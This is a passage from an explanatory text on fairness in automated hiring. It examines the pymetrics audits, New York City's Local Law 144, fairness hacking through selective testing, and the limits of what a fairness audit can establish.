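Deng and colleagues suggest that toolkits should warn users who are about to make a common mistake. For instance, a toolkit might explain proxies to someone who has just deleted the sex column. They also suggest prompting users to consider whether to build a model at all. Balayn and colleagues propose pop-up warnings, attention checks and training before first use, but they worry that these could become new boxes to tick.

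Neither group tested these ideas. Fairlearn gives some reason to doubt them, since practitioners don't always seem to heed its existing warnings. But someone who goes straight to the example code may never open the chapter on traps, so a warning that appears while they work might be more effective.

Checklists have a better record in other fields. Deng and colleagues point to medicine, aviation and structural engineering, where checklists help people complete tasks and also prompt important conversations. A fairness checklist would need questions that prompt such conversations, such as "Who loses a recommendation if we raise the threshold to 0.6, and who agreed to that?" A developer needs data and has to talk to a colleague to answer that, whereas they can answer "Have you considered fairness?" immediately and alone.

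Selbst and colleagues turn their five traps into a sequence of questions for designers. The first is whether a technical solution is appropriate, and the later ones cover its effects on people's behaviour, the meaning of fairness, the setting and the people involved. This order is useful because a team that has already spent money on a finished model will find it harder to conclude that it shouldn't have built one.

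They also recommend working with advocacy organisations and the people a system affects. A panel of such people could raise concerns that developers had missed, as the lay participants did with the telephone entry, but it probably wouldn't agree on one metric. Even counterfactual fairness accounted for only 24% of the lay participants' choices, and their limits ranged from 0% to 100%. Someone would still have to choose a metric and a limit, and an organisation can overrule a panel that has no power, as Amsterdam did with its council of welfare recipients.

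### Who has the time and the authority?

Better prompts won't help much if nobody has time to act on them. Balayn and colleagues heard from practitioners who did fairness work as volunteers within their organisations, and from others who didn't know who was responsible for it. Participants often said they could report possible harms, but that the people who had requested the model made the final decision about using it. One recalled telling a manager that a music service should recommend music worth listening to, and being told that the company was all about revenue.

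The survey by Deng and colleagues is consistent with this. Only five of 31 respondents said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness, and 22 of 24 said stakeholder demand was important in deciding whether to test for it. Ten respondents said their organisation would not provide enough time and resources to address a fairness concern, while 11 said it would.

A study by Balayn and colleagues gives some support to the idea that incentives matter more than the design of the tool, but does not establish it. The study found no notable difference between users of Fairlearn and users of AI Fairness 360 in how they thought about harms, while people who used the same toolkit differed widely. However, these toolkits have much in common, and a very different design might have had more effect. Participants also worked on tasks set by researchers, outside their own organisations,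 so the study recorded what they said about incentives without measuring the effect of those incentives. A proper test might give some teams a toolkit with better prompts, give others extra time and the power to delay a release, and compare their decisions.

Incentives can also lead a company to keep its fairness work private or avoid it. One participant thought a company would have trouble admitting publicly that it had changed some of a model's decisions to reduce bias, because people might see the change itself as bias. The effect of fairness results also depends on whether the person reading them has the authority to act. Amsterdam's pilot ended because the official responsible had the power to stop it. The same results might have had little effect in a company where the person reading them was responsible only for launching the product on time.

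## What does a passed fairness audit establish?

A passed fairness audit establishes that the system met a stated standard on the data the auditor used. People often take a pass to mean more, for instance that the system is fair to everyone it affects. Pymetrics, a company that sold screening software to employers, shows how much these two claims can differ. One team of outside researchers checked the company's testing procedure and passed it, but another team later found large racial gaps in many of the jobs the software screened for.

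### The audit that pymetrics passed

Applicants screened by pymetrics played short online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, the company trained a model on how at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role, usually high performers, played the games. The model then scored applicants by how closely their play resembled the employees'.

Before releasing a model, pymetrics ran it on a "bias group" of past players who had stated their race and sex. This group usually had more than 10,000 people, with equal proportions from each protected group. The protected groups' selection rates had to satisfy the four-fifths rule, and pymetrics released no model if none could meet this standard. The company published its testing code as audit-AI.

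In 2020, pymetrics paid Northeastern University to examine this process. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, asked five questions.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups |
| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | No |
| Could a client get a biased model past the test by supplying misleading data? | The auditors tried and failed |
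| Could a careless or dishonest employee release an untested model? | The software would allow it, but pymetrics required a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist |
| Does the way pymetrics fills in missing data distort the test? | Some groups had more missing data than others, but other ways of filling it in gave similar results |

The auditors were "comfortable stating that *pymetrics* passed the audit", subject to limits they set out in detail. They had agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or the groups, and not to test combinations such as Black women. They didn't examine whether the games predict job performance, or how pymetrics checked its models after release. They also had no direct way to check whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a particular job.

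The last of these limits can change the ratio substantially. Suppose a bank's model recommends 50% of white players and 45% of Black players in the bias group, a ratio of 0.90. The bank's real white applicants might come mostly from a university whose students play the games much as the bank's current staff do. If the model recommends 65% of these white applicants and still 45% of Black applicants, the ratio falls to 0.69.

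*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents this audit as an example of accountable AI done well. The praise seems fair within the audit's scope, since the auditors established that pymetrics ran the test it said it ran. But they didn't measure how its models treated actual applicants.

### One position at a time

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) measured this using records of 4.2 million applications submitted between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company that supplied the data could not edit or veto the research.

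When the researchers combined all the positions, every group was well above the 0.8 threshold.

| | Selection rate | Ratio to white applicants' rate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 |

Researchers at pymetrics had already reported a similar result. But US guidelines ask employers to assess each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the analysis for each position. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. The test statistic was:

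z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the rate of the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each, and p is the selection rate for the two groups combined. A gap is significant at the usual 5% level if z is at least 1.96. Suppose a position's model recommends 120 of 200 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.75 and z is 2.46, so the position fails. With the same rates but only 40 white and 20 Black applicants, z is 1.10, and the position isn't counted.

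Hundreds of such tests will produce some false alarms, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the 772 positions from the strongest evidence of a gap to the weakest. The significance threshold is 5% ÷ 772 for the first position, twice that for the second, three times that for the third, and so on. The correction accepts the lowest-ranked position that meets its own threshold, along with every position above it. It aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the accepted positions. The Bonferroni correction is stricter because it holds every position to the first threshold.

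| | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian applicants | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic applicants | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White applicants | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

About 40,000 applications from Black applicants, 25.9% of their total, went to the 82 positions. The share is high partly because a gap is easier to detect in a position with many applicants. If the models had selected Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 of these applications. That is an average gap of about 29 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points in the pooled figures.

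These results don't contradict the earlier audit, because the auditors checked a test on a reference sample, while Bommasani and colleagues looked at real applicants. The cut-offs also differed. The company's test used the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores, while the later study counted every score above 0.5 as a recommendation. The company said it withdrew models that failed checks after release, but those models would still appear in the four years of records.

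### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and 200 white and 200 Black people apply for each.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 100 of 200 (50%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0.71, against white applicants |
| Finance job | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.71, against Black applicants |
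| Both jobs | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths test on its own, but the jobs combined show perfect parity. The pooled figure therefore doesn't show the disadvantage Black applicants face in finance.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, uses a similar example. The example illustrates the principle well, but large opposite gaps seem to have been rare in the real data, where only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants after correction. More often, many positions with small gaps probably diluted the large gaps in others.

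Pooling can also hide gaps that all run in the same direction. Suppose the warehouse recommends 80% of its 100 white applicants and 62% of its 300 Black applicants, while the finance firm recommends 40% of its 300 white applicants and 30% of its 100 Black applicants. Black applicants do worse in both jobs, with ratios of 0.78 and 0.75. Yet the pooled selection rate is 54% for Black applicants and 50% for white applicants, because more of the Black applicants applied for the job that was easier to get. The Berkeley admissions figures show the same effect.

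Even grouping positions by type of occupation hid most of the gaps in the pymetrics data. Only architecture and engineering fell below 0.8, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and that group contained few positions. An auditor therefore has to examine each job separately, which makes the samples smaller and the results less certain. A vendor with thousands of applicants per position will usually still have enough data, but a small employer may not.

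### What the second study leaves open

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and the researchers didn't try to estimate it. They also left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. As a result, they expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact. They probably did undercount the people and positions affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low, since applicants who state their race may differ from those who don't.

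The test also compares each group with whichever group did best in that position, so chance tends to inflate the gaps. The correction for multiple positions doesn't remove this bias, so the false alarm rate may be somewhat higher than 5%. However, this bias is unlikely to explain an average gap of 29 points.

The jobs were also spread around the world. Only 16% of applicants were recorded as living in the United States, although more than half had no country recorded. The most common city was London. US employment guidelines don't govern jobs in London, so they may not have applied to some of the 82 positions.

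Even for an American job, an impact ratio is not a legal finding. An employer could still show that its test was job-related, and Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well the recommended applicants performed. They also couldn't tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model at a similar cost, or how employers used its recommendations.

Stanford HAI goes too far when it says the study shows that these tools "increase racial bias". The study established that the gaps existed, but it didn't compare the models with the recruiters who would otherwise have screened the same applicants. Those recruiters might have produced smaller or larger gaps.

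### New York's audit law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, since July 2023. Employers that use automated tools to help screen applicants must have an independent auditor test the tools every year. The audit must report selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Employers must publish a summary of the audit, and they must tell applicants about a tool at least ten business days before using it.

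New York City's Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for audits. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer doesn't have to take any specific action if the results suggest disparate impact, though other discrimination laws still apply. So an employer whose tool had an impact ratio of 0.5 would comply with Local Law 144 by publishing that figure.

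The city's guidance also leaves auditors and employers a good deal of freedom over the data:

- Several employers can pool their data on the same tool, even if they hire for different types of job. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time.
- An audit can cover only some regions or time periods, as long as the summary explains why.
- An auditor can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a pool of a million people, that could exclude a group of 19,999, which is more than enough for a precise estimate.
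- If an employer has too little data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data. The city has set no standard for significance or for test data.

One rule, stricter than common practice elsewhere, bars auditors from using estimates of applicants' race and instead requires them to report how many people's groups are unknown.

Pooling data across employers matters most here because it can hide low ratios for individual positions. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the auditor in the city's worked example appears to merge all the employers' data. If pymetrics' clients had followed that example, each could have published a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants, including employers whose own positions had ratios far below 0.8. The researchers recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position.

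*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) gives the perspective of a company that built software for these audits. It too lists the law's data requirements, coverage of demographic groups and use of impact ratios among the areas that need attention.

### An absent audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

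These figures don't establish that the other employers broke the law. Some may use no automated tool, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same model while only one needs an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

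The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Their sample was mainly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for other kinds of work, but the problem would be the same.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths rule's threshold. But employers decide whether to publish, and one had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The reports also left out 20% of impact ratios under the rule for small groups, most of them for Indigenous people.

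Employers have a financial reason not to publish poor audit results. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation could cost at most $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination suit. Published audits of hiring software therefore probably overrepresent tools with good results.

The city did little to counter this at first. The New York State Comptroller examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but its hotline misrouted 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools. City officials had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same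 audits. The city department that enforces the law agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better training and more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks. More inspections would probably make more audits public, but employers could still publish a pooled ratio.

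### Passing by choice or by luck

Kristof Meding and Thilo Hagendorff use the term "fairness hacking", in their 2024 paper *Fairness Hacking*, for presenting an unfair model as fair through selective testing. They describe two forms. In the first, the tester keeps one metric and changes which sensitive features to include. In the second, the tester keeps the features and searches for a metric that gives a good result. An auditor or developer can also choose the threshold, the sample or the version of the model. In the table below, each pair of results describes the same model or set of models.

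| Choice | Version that passes | Version that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Precision of 80% for both men and women | Selection rates of 50% for men and 30% for women (ratio 0.60) |
| Groups | Rates of 50% for white applicants and 49% for everyone else (0.99) | Among "everyone else", 56% for Asian and 36% for Black applicants (0.64) |
| Threshold | Recommending the top half of one group and 42% of the other (0.84) | Recommending the top 10% of one group and 6.9% of the other (0.69) |
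| Sample | The warehouse and finance jobs together (1.00) | The finance job alone (0.71) |

The first row uses the hiring company's model. In the second, there are twice as many Asian as Black applicants. In the third, both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, but one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. Small differences in average scores produce large ratios between the groups' selection rates near the top of the range, so a model can pass when an employer interviews half its applicants and fail when the employer interviews only a few. In the pymetrics audit, the model that Wilson and colleagues studied most closely passed at thresholds up to the 80th percentile, which doesn't establish that it would pass for an employer that interviews only the top tenth.

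A team may have a good reason for each choice, but even an honest team will tend to find the reasons for a passing version more convincing if it chooses after seeing the results.

A model can also pass by luck. Suppose its true selection rates are 50% and 38%, a ratio of 0.76. In a sample of 100 people from each group, the observed ratio will reach the 0.8 needed to pass about 38% of the time. If the company tests five separate samples, such as five different months, it has about a 90% chance of at least one pass. A reader who sees only the report from a passing month can't tell whether the other months failed.

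Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall warn of a related problem in *D-hacking* (2024), where a team trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the smallest gap on its test data. That small gap is usually partly due to chance, so the gap is likely to be wider among new applicants. This can happen even when the team wants the fairest model, and US law encourages such searches through its test of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

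Pymetrics used its bias group both to search for a model with little bias and to check the final one. The group had more than 10,000 people, so chance probably had little effect on the result. A more serious weakness was that the group differed from real applicants. But if a company tests dozens of models on a few hundred people, chance alone could explain why one passes.

Auditors and developers can use methods that scientists use to prevent similar problems in their own research. An auditor can write down the metric, groups, threshold and dates before seeing any results, and then report every comparison made. The developer can set aside data that play no part in choosing the model and use them once, for the final test. Meding and Hagendorff think such defences work better against selective choices of groups than against a search for a favourable metric, because people can honestly disagree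 about which metric is right.

### Access and independence

Different kinds of access let auditors answer different questions. Wilson and colleagues had pymetrics' source code, internal documents and the complete data for one client project, so they could check the testing procedure. Bommasani and colleagues had little information about how pymetrics developed its models, but they had the results for millions of applications, so they could find gaps that the procedure had missed.

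An auditor working under Local Law 144 may have neither kind of access. Vendors usually control a tool's training data and inner workings, but the law places its duties on employers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to work out how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who receives only a table of selection rates can check the arithmetic, but not whether the employer left out a month with unfavorable results.

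Data from many employers can also reveal harms that no single employer's audit would find. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% were rejected for all of them. If the four decisions were independent, the average rejection rate of 42% would leave only about 3% rejected every time. Some employers shared a model, and applicants' game results carried over between applications for up to 330 days. Even if every position had an impact ratio of 1, the same individuals could be rejected everywhere they applied.

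Independence is separate from access, and Wilson and colleagues took sensible precautions to protect it. They published the contract and budget, kept their tests secret from pymetrics and reserved the right to publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. The university received the money as a grant before the auditors delivered their findings.

The auditors still depended on the company in some ways. It selected the sample of past projects, though at random for five of the six, and the auditors assumed that it was acting in good faith. Four of its employees co-wrote the paper, which states that they didn't alter the audit's methods or results. But the agreed scope probably limited the audit more than any pressure from the company did, because a fully independent auditor who agreed to the same five questions would have missed the same gaps.

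New York bars auditors who work for the employer or vendor, helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. It doesn't keep a list of approved auditors. Employers choose their own, so an auditor who often reports bad results may lose business to one who doesn't. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* concludes from early hiring audits and incentives like this that auditing alone won't produce accountability. It calls for specific standards and regulatory oversight.

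Both pymetrics studies depended on a company that chose to open its records. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from doing the same. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms. Without such a requirement, the companies most willing to be examined may get the worst publicity while the others go unexamined.

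### Which claims can an audit support?

Passing a parity test does not show that a tool works, since a lottery would also pass. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) criticises fairness evaluations for often assuming that the tool is competent. It also cites a study of age discrimination in hiring, in which models appeared unbiased until the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data and found a ten-point gap.

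The table below sorts common claims about hiring software by how far an audit of selection rates and code can support them.

| Claim | Can an audit support it? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The software calculates the stated metric correctly | Yes | The source code and a repeat of the calculation |
| The model doesn't take race or sex as an input | Yes | The full list of inputs and the training code |
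| The impact ratio was at least 0.8 for these groups, in this job and period | Yes | Every decision in the period, recorded groups, and the number of people in each |
| The tool meets the same standard for every employer and job | With further evidence | Separate results for each position, with enough applicants to test |
| Future applicants will fare similarly | With further evidence | Tests on new applicants, repeated whenever the model, threshold or applicant pool changes |
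| Groups left out of the report fare no worse | With further evidence | Data on those groups and their combinations, pooled over time within the same job if they are small |
| The scores identify good workers equally well in each group | With further evidence | A sound measure of job performance, including for some people the tool would reject |
| No less discriminatory model would have worked as well | With further evidence | Results for the alternatives on data not used to choose among them |
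| The tool reduces discrimination compared with human recruiters | With further evidence | Decisions by both on comparable applicants |
| The employer has obeyed discrimination law | No | A legal judgement on the cause of any gap, its justification and the alternatives |
| The tool is fair | No | A reasoned choice about what fairness requires in this setting, open to challenge by the people affected |
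| An employer with no published audit uses no automated tool | No | An inspection by someone with the power to demand records |
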